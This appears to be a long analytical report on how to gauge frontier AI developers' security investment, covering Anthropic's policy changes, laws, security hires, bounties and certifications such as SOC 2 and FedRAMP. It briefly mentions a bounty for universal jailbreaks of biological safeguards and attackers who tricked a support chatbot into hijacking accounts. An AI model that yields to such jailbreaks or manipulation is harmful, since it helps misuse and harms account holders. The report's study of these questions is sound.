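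Anthropic's outside reviewers might not notice that a security team was too small, because Anthropic requires them to have experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities but not in security. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. The review did not cover the defences around the model weights.

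### How version 3 changed Anthropic's security promises

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The next security standard, ASL-4, was vague, but Karnofsky writes that people generally took it to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. Outsiders could therefore expect Anthropic either to build that protection as its models improved or to stop.

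Version 3, from February 2026, removed that expectation. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but it now only recommends protection at RAND's SL4 for the whole industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Now it begins with weaker protection, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The earlier promise was therefore conditional, though many readers thought otherwise.

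Anthropic (2026) wrote when announcing the change that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" but might be unable to do the same at higher levels. It cited RAND's view that SL5 is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if it stopped while less careful developers carried on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

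Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. If he is right, such protection would mainly have meant giving up progress on the models or much of their use, and a much larger security budget would not have been enough. Anthropic could therefore have dropped the promise even if it had all the security staff it wanted, which limits what we can learn from the change.

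Karnofsky also thinks the old policy misdirected effort. It led Anthropic to build up its security capacity more aggressively, but staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make it harder to copy out files as large as model weights. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic neglected many smaller improvements as a result. The company was also under pressure to conclude that its models had not reached the next threshold, because reaching it could have forced a pause. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Still, conditional promises are an uncertain guide to spending, because the company usually decides whether the condition has been met.

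Critics reply that flexibility leaves outsiders with little to rely on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, but it would judge the strength of its own argument. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic has said what it will do if it is clearly ahead, and what it will do if its competitors have strong safeguards. It makes no promise for the case he considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards.

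Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep. On resources, they mainly suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which they think would cost relatively little.

Karnofsky's objection to rigid commitments applies less to that suggestion than to a list of required controls, because a company can reassign staff as threats change but would still have to build any control it had promised. But a company could reach a minimum headcount by relabelling people, so a useful minimum would have to define security work and be stated in full-time equivalents. Anthropic instead dropped its old expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security.

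In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its S-1 that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expects from future models. For that threshold, its policy recommends that developers have security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic's own plan at that point includes experimental security projects and close monitoring of its internal AI development, but no promise to reach SL4. Treating the recommendation as a promise would therefore overstate the resources Anthropic has committed to security.

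### What Anthropic's roadmap shows about its capacity

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. The company does not consider these hard commitments, but it reports publicly on whether it meets them. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to motivate staff almost as well as the old threat of a pause, though he acknowledges this is an open question.

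Anthropic's goals have dates, so outsiders can see when the company runs short of time or people. *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the earlier versions. In February 2026 Anthropic listed seven candidate "moonshot" projects, its term for ambitious security research. One was a pilot of continuous vetting for employees in high-risk jobs. Another would have given staff access to models only through controlled interfaces, so that researchers never handled the weights. Anthropic promised to start one to three of the projects by 1 April, and it started two.

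The larger of the two was a small-scale trial of research under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. In the fairly modest first phase, Anthropic had until 15 May to list the components it would need and prepare a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed this phase to 30 September. It said it had decided "to focus the relevant resources" on its goal of general hardening, meaning many smaller improvements across the company. It expected these to do more for safety in the short term.

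This entry is some of the best public evidence that Anthropic's security capacity was limited. The company had already reassigned about 150 engineers to that spring's hardening effort, but it couldn't or wouldn't spare the people to finish an inventory and a preliminary cost analysis on time. Money was probably not the obstacle, since Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter. The company probably had too few people who understood both its systems and very demanding security, and product engineers on loan could not easily replace them.

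According to the same entry, Anthropic had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible soon, so it might have postponed the project even with more staff. Organisations of any size have to choose between tasks. The entry therefore shows that Anthropic had to make a trade-off in security, but it is almost no help in judging whether the team had 100 people or 500.

Anthropic finished the first phase by the new deadline, though it put off some of the work it had described. It said in its October update that it had not focused on matching physical security controls, "in favor of other work". It completed the inventory and began putting the controls into use. It also tested how much the isolated environments would reduce productivity, but published no figure. That figure would be one of the most useful for judging how much of a burden strong security places on an AI developer.

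The other project produced a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that an intruder had replaced or altered a model. While building it, Anthropic began to attach digital signatures to all the text its models process internally, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless error.

The remaining dates raise the question of whether Anthropic has enough capacity. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of its hardening improvements by 1 July 2027, and to make substantial progress on recording and monitoring all critical AI development by 1 January. But the company thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, much of the hardening could arrive months after the models that most need it. A developer with spare security staff would presumably have chosen an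 earlier date, although some improvements take time however many people work on them.

Employees receive the unredacted roadmap and may notice if the company quietly abandons a goal, but the public would depend on one of them to disclose it.

### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. According to METR's excerpt from the law, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company uses cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or insiders, and describe the internal governance that ensures the company carries out its plans.

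The law sets no minimum level of security, and it doesn't require a company to state how many people work on security or how much it spends. A developer could comply with a short description of modest controls, as long as it had them. It may also redact details to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets if it explains the redactions in general terms. The public therefore learns which kinds of control a company uses, but probably not how many people run them.

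Requiring companies to comply with their own frameworks could discourage them from publishing numbers. If a developer wrote that 5% of its staff would work on security and the share fell to 4%, it might face a penalty, while a competitor that had promised only "appropriate" staffing would be safe. Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic moved to non-binding goals to avoid violating such laws. Anthropic has not given that as a reason, and it addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. But the timing leaves that possibility open, since Anthropic dropped its staffing percentage less than two months after the Californian law took effect.

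New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will add little information about security resources. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, including on the security of model weights. Companies will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Faster reports may reveal security failures sooner, but the act does not require companies to publish their security headcount or budget.

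The European Union comes closest to regulating resources. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code requires developers to specify which attackers their security should stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. This could cover more attackers than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which since May 2025 has excluded insiders with access to the weights.

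The code also requires a signatory's management to oversee whether the people responsible for managing severe risks, including security risks, have appropriate resources. It lists staff, funding, computing power and access to information. It doesn't define "appropriate", so two companies with very different budgets could both claim to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it.

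Most of the resulting information goes to regulators. California law requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In Europe, signatories give their full frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce risk. Williams and Freund think the contents are broadly similar to those of Anthropic's public Risk Reports, which give some idea of how much detail to expect. In the first Risk Report, published in February 2026, the section on notable security controls takes up about one page of 104.

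Since August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to request information from developers and to fine them. It could therefore ask a company how many people protect its model weights and what they cost, but it would not have to publish the answer.

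## Do appointments and announcements show real investment?

Between revisions of their safety frameworks, AI companies announce new security chiefs, directors with military careers, and rewards for people who report flaws. Some of these steps require almost no money or staff, while others occupy many of a company's engineers. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the announcement commits money or people, whether an outsider could later check that the company followed through, and whether a company that invested little in security would make the same announcement.

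The most important question about an appointment or announcement is how likely a company that invests little in security would be to make it too. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a company is equally likely to invest heavily or lightly. If 90% of heavy investors and 80% of light investors would publish a general statement of commitment to security, seeing one raises the chance that this company invests heavily from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of heavy investors but only 15% of light investors would move a large group of engineers to security, seeing that move raises the chance from 50% to 80%. Even a sincere statement can therefore be very weak evidence of heavy investment, because light investors may be almost as likely to publish one.

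### A general on OpenAI's board

On 13 June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, to its board. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had set up about two weeks earlier to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI linked his appointment to protecting its training computers, model weights and customer data (OpenAI, 2024). It also wanted his help in understanding how AI could defend hospitals, schools and banks, which is separate from securing OpenAI's own systems.

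Paul Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board committed very little staff time. Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) describes him as the founding director of its Institute of National Defense, a research professor and a special adviser to its chancellor. If he gave OpenAI two days a month, that would be about a tenth of a full-time job. Outsiders can confirm that he joined the board, but they can't check whether he influenced any budget.

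On a favourable reading, he improved oversight. Few people know more about how state agencies break into networks, and managers may find it harder to give a vague answer to a former NSA director than to an investor. An outside expert could also make the committee more independent, since its original members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to examine.

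The less favourable reading is that OpenAI wanted to reassure governments and customers. The Decoder notes that the company had been criticised for weeks over safety, after its superalignment team broke up, and that it was also working with the US military on cybersecurity. A famous general could help with both the criticism and the military work. But Roytburg (2024) reports that Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, responded to the appointment by telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products.

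Both readings could be right, but neither makes the appointment good evidence of spending. A company with weak security might want a famous director even more than one with strong security. OpenAI hired a senior security executive four months later, which a worried director might have urged, but a company growing that fast would probably have done so anyway.

Later national security appointments have even less to do with OpenAI's own defences. In November 2026, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as its Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. He will advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, with a focus on US allies, and help OpenAI's teams understand what national security institutions need. The role sounds closer to sales and diplomacy than to protecting model weights.

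Anthropic's appointments should also be treated cautiously as evidence of security investment. Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine, who heads the think tank Center for a New American Security, had joined the trust that helps govern the company. His expertise is in foreign policy and defence, and Anthropic presented him as someone who understands AI's effect on geopolitics. When Chris Liddell, a former deputy White House chief of staff, joined the board in February 2026, Anthropic stressed his experience in technology, public service and governance, so his appointment isn't a reason to change estimates of the security budget.

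The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, says his main concern is losing control of advanced AI, so he mostly adds to the safety half of the committee's work. He also warns against treating his joining as an endorsement of OpenAI's practices, and thinks people should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is a good one for security too, and a board appointment doesn't meet it.

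### New security chiefs

Hiring a chief information security officer (CISO) is a stronger sign of investment than appointing a board director, because the CISO's job is full-time and the company has to pay for it. But a CISO is still only one person, and often replaces someone who has left.

de la Garza, Knight and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Black Box*, a podcast from the investment firm a16z, brought together the security heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three companies therefore had one by then, so having a security chief no longer distinguishes heavy investors from light ones. It is more useful to ask whether an appointment added a senior person.

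| Date | Company | What changed | Effect on the number of senior security leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Dane Stuckey joined alongside Matt Knight | One more |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Vitaly Gudanets became CISO and Jason Clinton became his deputy | One more |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Knight announced his resignation | One fewer |
| July 2026 | Meta | Assaf Keren succeeded Guy Rosen | None, after a handover |

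Stuckey had been CISO of the data analytics company Palantir for more than six years before joining OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* calls Knight the head of security, while Maginative's *Former Palantir CISO Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI* describes the two men as co-CISOs. Either way, OpenAI was now paying for two experienced security leaders, up from one. Stuckey made a generic statement about meeting the highest standards for compliance, trust and security. Within six months OpenAI had hired outside attackers to test its defences and raised its rewards for reported flaws, but nobody outside the company knows how much of that was his doing.

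Knight was OpenAI's first security hire, in 2020. Storyboard18 (2026) reports that in recent years he also led security-focused research and product development, which resulted in the launch of Aardvark, a tool that uses AI to help defend software. So even OpenAI's top security executive wasn't spending all his time on the company's own security. Counting only hires would also leave out his departure, fifteen months after Stuckey arrived.

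Gudanets joined Anthropic from Netflix, where he had been CISO for nearly four years after more than a decade at Google. The Stack reports that Clinton, the previous security chief, stayed on as his deputy, so Anthropic was paying both. Hill, in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*, reports that the company was also hiring for incident response, cloud security and the isolation of programs from one another. Later evidence fits a real expansion. Anthropic still had 24 openings in its security group in April 2026, and it moved engineers to security and related work that spring. An executive hire followed by recruitment across several teams is much better evidence of investment than the hire alone.

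Some executives who oversee security should not be counted as security hires. Anthropic announced that its new chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, would oversee security along with product, compute, infrastructure, inference and data science. The company would have needed a chief technology officer even if its security team had stayed the same size.

Meta's appointment of Assaf Keren as CISO is weak evidence of real investment because it filled a vacancy that a company of Meta's size could hardly leave open. SecurityWeek's *Assaf Keren Appointed New CISO of Meta* reports that Rosen had been the company's first CISO, from 2022. According to The Next Web's *Meta hires Assaf Keren from Qualtrics and PayPal* (2026), attackers had hijacked more than 20,000 Instagram accounts in June by tricking a customer support chatbot. Keren says he wants to build trust into AI at a scale that touches billions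 of people, but he may spend much of his time protecting users' accounts rather than model weights.

Google could give DeepMind more security staff without announcing it, so a lack of news about DeepMind's security leadership would be weak evidence of low investment. For xAI, the clearest sign is a job advertisement, *SOC Manager* (2026), posted in January for someone to run the daily work of its security operations centre, the team that watches for intrusions. The wording suggests the centre already existed, but the advertisement doesn't give its size. The salary of $110,000 to $170,000 plus equity was less than half of what OpenAI offered an engineer to detect insider threats. Location and duties may explain part of the difference, but the pay gives little sign that xAI was outbidding its competitors for security leaders.

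### Bounties and hired attackers

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) is more useful than most announcements because it contains a few facts that outsiders could check. In it, OpenAI raised its maximum reward for reporting a serious flaw from $20,000 to $100,000 and named an outside firm, SpecterOps, as a partner in continuous simulated attacks on its office, cloud and production systems.

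A fivefold increase in the maximum payout need not increase spending fivefold. Soon after the programme started, Fortune (2023) found 14 reported flaws and an average payout of $1,287.50, with most rewards between $200 and $300. If that average covered all 14, OpenAI had paid about $18,000 in total, less than the $20,000 it offered for a single exceptional discovery. Even ten payouts a year at the new maximum would cost only $1 million, a little over 1% of the invented firm's $79 million annual security budget in the low case.

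The offer is still better evidence than a statement of values. A high reward would be a risky promise for a company that had neglected its systems, because it could have to pay for many serious flaws. OpenAI limits the risk by reserving the top reward for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" and deciding for itself which reports qualify. Researchers who felt cheated could complain in public, which gives the company some reason to be fair.

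Naming SpecterOps also makes the claim easier to check, since the firm could contradict it. Hired attackers cost real money, although OpenAI didn't say how much. A company that invested little in security might still hire them occasionally because customers ask for it, but continuous testing is a larger commitment. Its value depends on whether the company has enough people to fix what the testers find. OpenAI wrote only that it was growing its security programme "across several dimensions" and looking for engineers. The 30 job listings from its Security team in October 2026 show that it was still hiring, but the post gives no headcount or budget, so we can't tell how much the team had grown.

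OpenAI has followed through on the outside testing. In November 2026 it announced its next internal "security sprint", in which researchers from another firm, Cathedral, will use OpenAI's models to attack its defences alongside its own staff. Hale (2026), in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, reports that the company was raising its bounties again. These announcements came about three weeks after the arrest over the recording device at OpenAI's offices, when the company had an obvious reason to publicise its security work. The timing doesn't make the work less real, but the announcement dates are poor evidence of when the spending began.

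Two of OpenAI's other bounty programmes target misuse and have little to do with intrusion, so they belong only in the all-in count. OpenAI (2026) launched one in March for safety and abuse problems that may not count as security flaws, and Quinn gives its maximum reward as $7,500. In the other, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward in July to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past all of its biological safeguards.

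### Whose systems does the money protect?

The largest sums in security announcements usually go towards protecting people outside the company. A simple way to sort the programmes is to ask whose systems would be less safe if the company cancelled them. OpenAI's own systems would be less safe without its SpecterOps contract. Ending its cybersecurity grants, which had funded 28 research projects from more than a thousand applications by March 2025, would mostly hurt outside researchers and the people who use their work.

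Anthropic announced two programmes with dollar figures in 2026. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) introduced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. StateScoop describes a commitment of up to $15 million for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Smaller governments can each apply for up to $100,000 of it. Together the two programmes come to as much as $50 million, more than 60% of the invented firm's security budget in the low case. Including this money in an estimate of what Anthropic spends on protecting itself would badly distort the estimate.

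The two programmes may cost Anthropic less than $50 million. StateScoop reports that the government programme provides Claude credits, and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) says the same of the open-source fund. If a dollar of credit costs Anthropic 40 cents to supply, the two programmes would cost at most $20 million, and less if recipients don't use all their credits. Some recipients may also become paying customers later.

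In October Anthropic (2026) added the Cyber Mission, which offers free scans to open-source projects and sends engineers to help defend power grids, water systems and transport networks. The engineers' time is a real investment, but some of them may have skills that Anthropic's own security department needs. If so, the programme could increase the number of security experts on the payroll while competing with that department for scarce staff.

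Spending on security products partly overlaps with spending on internal security, since OpenAI tests its own systems with the models it sells to defenders. An estimate of internal security spending should include the hours and computing a company uses to secure its own systems, but not the cost of developing the product or giving it away.

Companies have little reason to separate announcements about their own security from those about helping others with theirs. OpenAI's news page, *Security*, lists its efforts against a campaign to copy its models' abilities close to a programme for "frontline defenders" at other organisations. Counting the posts under that heading would show how often OpenAI talks about security, but very little about how well it protects itself.

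### A reassignment that OpenAI did not announce

OpenAI's largest known assignment of staff to its own security became public through the press. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a republished Reuters report, describes an internal effort led by Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development. According to one person familiar with the matter, he reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) carries the same Reuters story, so it isn't a second source.

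If the account is right, the move was a far larger investment than any appointment. The report doesn't say how many production engineers there were or how long those moved would stay. If there were between 200 and 1,000, a quarter would be 50 to 250 people, and three months of their work would come to between 12 and 63 person-years. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working, but the quoted reply doesn't include a number.

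A large reassignment can also mean that a company had invested too little before, since a developer with a strong permanent security team might never need to move so many people at once. The reassignment is therefore good evidence that OpenAI increased its effort in August 2026, but it does little to show that its earlier effort was adequate.

Anthropic's announcement of its own reassignment that spring was easier to assess because it gave more detail, though outsiders still have to take most of it on trust. But Anthropic also said in August that it had paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models while it strengthened containment and monitoring, and the organisations that run those evaluations would know whether they had been paused.

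## Do certifications and government authorisations show how much is invested?

Leading AI developers hold several security certificates, none of which comes with a published headcount or budget. At best, the certificates support a rough minimum estimate of investment, because a company needs people to run its controls and to prove to an auditor that they work. Developers get certified because large customers and government agencies often ask for certificates before they hand over data. A certificate should still be better evidence than an announcement, because an outsider has looked at the company's security.

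### What the examiners check

SOC 2 is a standard from the American accounting profession for companies that handle other people's data. A company describes its controls and hires an accounting firm to examine them. A Type 1 report covers the controls' design on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, if a company promises to close departing employees' accounts within a day, a Type 2 auditor might pick 25 people who left during the period and check when each account was closed. Companies largely choose their own controls, so two companies with very different protection can both get clean reports.

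ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security. The company decides which parts of its business to include, lists the risks, and explains which of the standard's 93 suggested controls it has left out. It also hires a certification body, which issues a three-year certificate and returns each year for a smaller audit. ISO 42001 takes the same approach to managing AI systems, including their effects on people. It deals more with safety than with security, and a company could be certified while protecting its model weights poorly.

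FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. *Cloud Security*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the traditional process. The company writes a security plan, and an outside assessor tests the service and reports on it. The company then lists the weaknesses and when it will fix them, and a government agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A service can be approved with known flaws. The approval level depends on how much harm a breach could do, with low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm.

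A faster FedRAMP process called 20x opened fully in 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that it relies on measured security indicators rather than written descriptions alone. Its Classes B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels, and Class A is a new entry level.

The Defense Department has its own scale of impact levels for cloud services. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency approves services at these levels, adding military requirements to FedRAMP's assessments.

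### How many people does a certificate imply?

None of these schemes sets a minimum number of security staff, so any headcount has to be estimated from the work they require. For SOC 2, one full-time employee could plausibly collect the evidence if engineers already run the controls. ISO 27001 also requires internal audits by people who aren't checking their own work. That takes at least two people, though one could be a contractor and neither needs to work on it full-time.

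GAO collected cost estimates for FedRAMP authorisations. It asked 13 cloud providers what they had spent on them between 2020 and 2022, and eight gave figures. Those eight reported about $12.4 million in total, an average of $1.6 million each, with individual figures ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Security Boulevard's *GAO report details FedRAMP ATO challenges and costs* (2024) wrongly attributes the total to all 13 providers, which would make the average about $950,000.

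Much of the range comes from what each provider counted. Four left out their own labour and contractors. One reported about $367,000, which was only the assessor's fee, while a small business reported $3 million for the assessor, labour, contractors and improvements to its systems. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, $3 million would pay for at most 12 person-years of labour. The highest estimate, $3.7 million, is less than 5% of the invented firm's yearly security budget in the low case, and it is mostly a one-time cost.

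The number of controls also gives a rough estimate of the staff required. FedScoop's *xAI is working to get Grok approved for wider government use* reports that xAI must meet more than 400 controls for FedRAMP High. If each takes 10 hours a year to maintain and document, 400 controls take 4,000 hours, or about two full-time equivalents. At 50 hours each, they take about ten. Both hourly figures are guesses, and automation under FedRAMP 20x could lower them.

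| Scheme | Usual effort | Rough minimum staff (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Evidence covering 3–12 months, usually renewed yearly | 1 |
| ISO 27001 | Full audit every three years, smaller ones between | 1, shared by at least two people |
| ISO 42001 | Same cycle as ISO 27001 | Less than 1 extra |
| FedRAMP | $0.3–3.7 million for a first approval in 2020–22 | 2–10 |
| Impact levels 4–6 | FedRAMP work plus military requirements | More than FedRAMP, unless a cloud provider holds the approval |

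These numbers shouldn't be added together, because the same evidence often serves several audits. A developer that holds the first four in its own name probably has at least three people's worth of audit and evidence work. The invented firm has 30 compliance staff, well above that minimum.

Claims of 24-hour cover can make the minimum security headcount look higher than it is. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes a security team with someone on call at all times. Keeping one person on shift around the clock takes about five full-time employees, but people on call can sleep until an alarm wakes them. Six engineers could each be on call one week in six and spend the rest of their time on other work.

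### Who holds what

OpenAI gives the most detailed account of its certificates. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which audits apply to each product, and its *Security & privacy* page describes what each audit examined. That page also lists a badge from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, but the badge is a "Level One Self-Assessment", so no outside auditor has to check it.

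Anthropic publishes a shorter list for its commercial products. The public evidence for xAI's SOC 2 report is weaker, because it comes from a reseller's sales page, Carahsoft's *Procure xAI Grok Enterprise through GSA OneGov*. The table also includes certificates from Texas, which runs its own programme for cloud services.

| Developer | Certificate or approval | What it covers | Date or status |
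|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | API and business versions of ChatGPT | Current in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | ISO 27001 | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, among others | Current in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | ISO 42001 | Consumer and business products and models | Undated |
| OpenAI | FedRAMP Moderate (20x pilot) | Government versions of ChatGPT and the API | Announced April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Texas, Level 2 | The same government versions | Current in July 2026 |
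| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 | Commercial products | Undated |
| Anthropic | Texas, Level 2 | Claude for Enterprise and the API | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| Anthropic | FedRAMP, in its own name | Claude Enterprise | In process, November 2026 |
| Google | FedRAMP Class B (20x pilot) | Gemini for Government | Held in November 2026 |
| xAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | Grok Enterprise | Undated |
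| xAI | FedRAMP High | Grok | Sought in 2026 with the Department of Agriculture as sponsor |

Certification dates are a poor guide to when a company did the work. FedRAMP gives 9 January 2026 as OpenAI's certification date, but OpenAI (2026) announced the moderate level on 27 April. The January date may belong to an earlier approval at the low level. In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) put ChatGPT Enterprise first in a fast track for AI services. OpenAI then planned to finish the low level by early November. To qualify for the fast track, a service had to be able to meet the requirements within two months. Most of ChatGPT Enterprise's controls must therefore have existed already, so the approval is better evidence of earlier investment than of a large increase in hiring in 2026.

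OpenAI wrote that its security and engineering teams had put the required measures in place, collected evidence and gone through review cycles. It didn't say how many people took part or for how long.

### The research cluster outside the audit

The main limit of these certificates is their scope, as OpenAI's compliance list shows. The list covers eight business products and two government products, all available for customers to buy. It has no entry for the clusters where OpenAI trains its models or the systems where researchers keep unreleased weights. OpenAI's SOC 2 report on ChatGPT Enterprise could therefore accurately report no problems even if an intruder had copied an unfinished model from a research cluster.

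Anthropic's Texas certificate has the same limit. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) describes Claude as running in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". Production normally means the systems that serve customers, not those used for research. The certificate's description covers sign-in, user permissions, logs and the separation of customers' data. These protect what customers send to Claude, but they are little evidence that a model Anthropic hasn't released is secure.

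Product audits probably help research security somewhat, because staff vetting and laptop controls often apply across a company, and production systems hold the weights of released models. OpenAI's ISO 42001 certificate covers models as well as products, but the standard doesn't test whether someone could steal the models. OpenAI also says that outside parties regularly attack and audit its infrastructure. Those tests may include the research clusters, but OpenAI doesn't publish their scope, so they can't make up for what the certificates leave out.

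Government versions of a product can also have fewer features than the commercial ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says that the FedRAMP versions initially lack some features. Leaving features out is sensible, since each one must be secured and documented, but it also means that a company can win approval by removing features rather than expanding its security team.

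### How developers borrow controls from cloud providers

A developer that runs its product on an approved cloud can inherit controls, meaning it relies on protections that the provider already operates and has had assessed, such as guarding the buildings and destroying old disks. Some controls are shared. For example, the provider supplies encryption, but the developer has to switch it on and manage the keys. The developer remains responsible for its own code and its employees' access.

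Suppose a service needs 400 controls. The provider handles 150, the developer handles 100, and the two companies share the other 150. If the developer does half the work on the shared controls, it does the equivalent of 175 controls, and the provider's staff do the rest. The earlier estimate of two to ten full-time equivalents then falls to about one to four.

Anthropic has relied far more on other companies' authorisations. Anthropic's *Claude for government* explains that its FedRAMP High product runs inside Palantir's environment and that FedRAMP lists the approval under Palantir's name. Agencies can also use Claude at the FedRAMP High level through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic's own API and Claude Enterprise have no FedRAMP approval, and FedRAMP lists Anthropic's application as "not yet certified".

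The approvals don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the larger security team. Anthropic ranks higher by the highest level available, since OpenAI has reached only the moderate level. But OpenAI holds its approval for a service it manages itself, which makes it better evidence of work by the company's own staff. OpenAI also rents infrastructure from cloud providers, though, and presumably inherits some controls from them.

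FedScoop reported in June 2025 that Amazon had won approvals to run both Claude and Llama for sensitive government work. As Anthropic points out, FedRAMP and the impact levels apply to cloud services, not to AI models. Llama is an extreme case because Meta publishes its weights, so Amazon can run the models on its own servers and Meta has no secret weights to protect. The Llama approval is therefore evidence about Amazon's security, but almost none about Meta's.

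### Why approval is weak evidence against state attackers

Anthropic describes FedRAMP High and impact levels 4 and 5 as the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified information. They are demanding, but an approval is a judgement about risk, and officials sometimes make it with poor information. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, report that government reviewers complained in late 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" for GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product. The reviewers couldn't vouch for its security, but FedRAMP approved it anyway. Dudley and Burke also point to a possible conflict of interest, since companies hire and pay their own assessors.

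The Microsoft case is also a reason not to infer headcount from approvals. Microsoft has a far larger security workforce than most AI start-ups, yet it struggled for years to explain how it protected data moving between its servers. Perplexity, a much smaller AI search company, was the first to get a Class C certificate under the full 20x rules. A small team with a simple, well-documented product may pass more easily than a very large team with an old, complicated system.

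A determined state would still have ways to attack a company that had passed a perfect audit. FedRAMP's traditional process draws on sets of baseline controls from NIST, the US standards agency, which calls them "a starting point" for organisations to adapt to their own risks. Anthropic's former policy listed SOC 2 and NIST's controls as guidance for its ASL-3 standard, which did not cover attacks by states that single the company out.

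Some government environments are meant to stop foreign intelligence agencies. Claude is available in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret regions, where a copy of the weights may be very hard to steal. But if the same weights also run on an ordinary commercial cloud, or are stored in a research cluster that no certificate covers, a spy can target those copies instead.

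## What do former employees and security incidents tell us?

Former employees may know how well a company protects the research systems that security certificates mostly don't cover, and security incidents sometimes expose those systems. Both sources can reveal information that the company would rather not publish. But former employees' knowledge quickly goes out of date, and the incidents that become public may not be typical of all incidents.

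### From two part-timers to a few dozen

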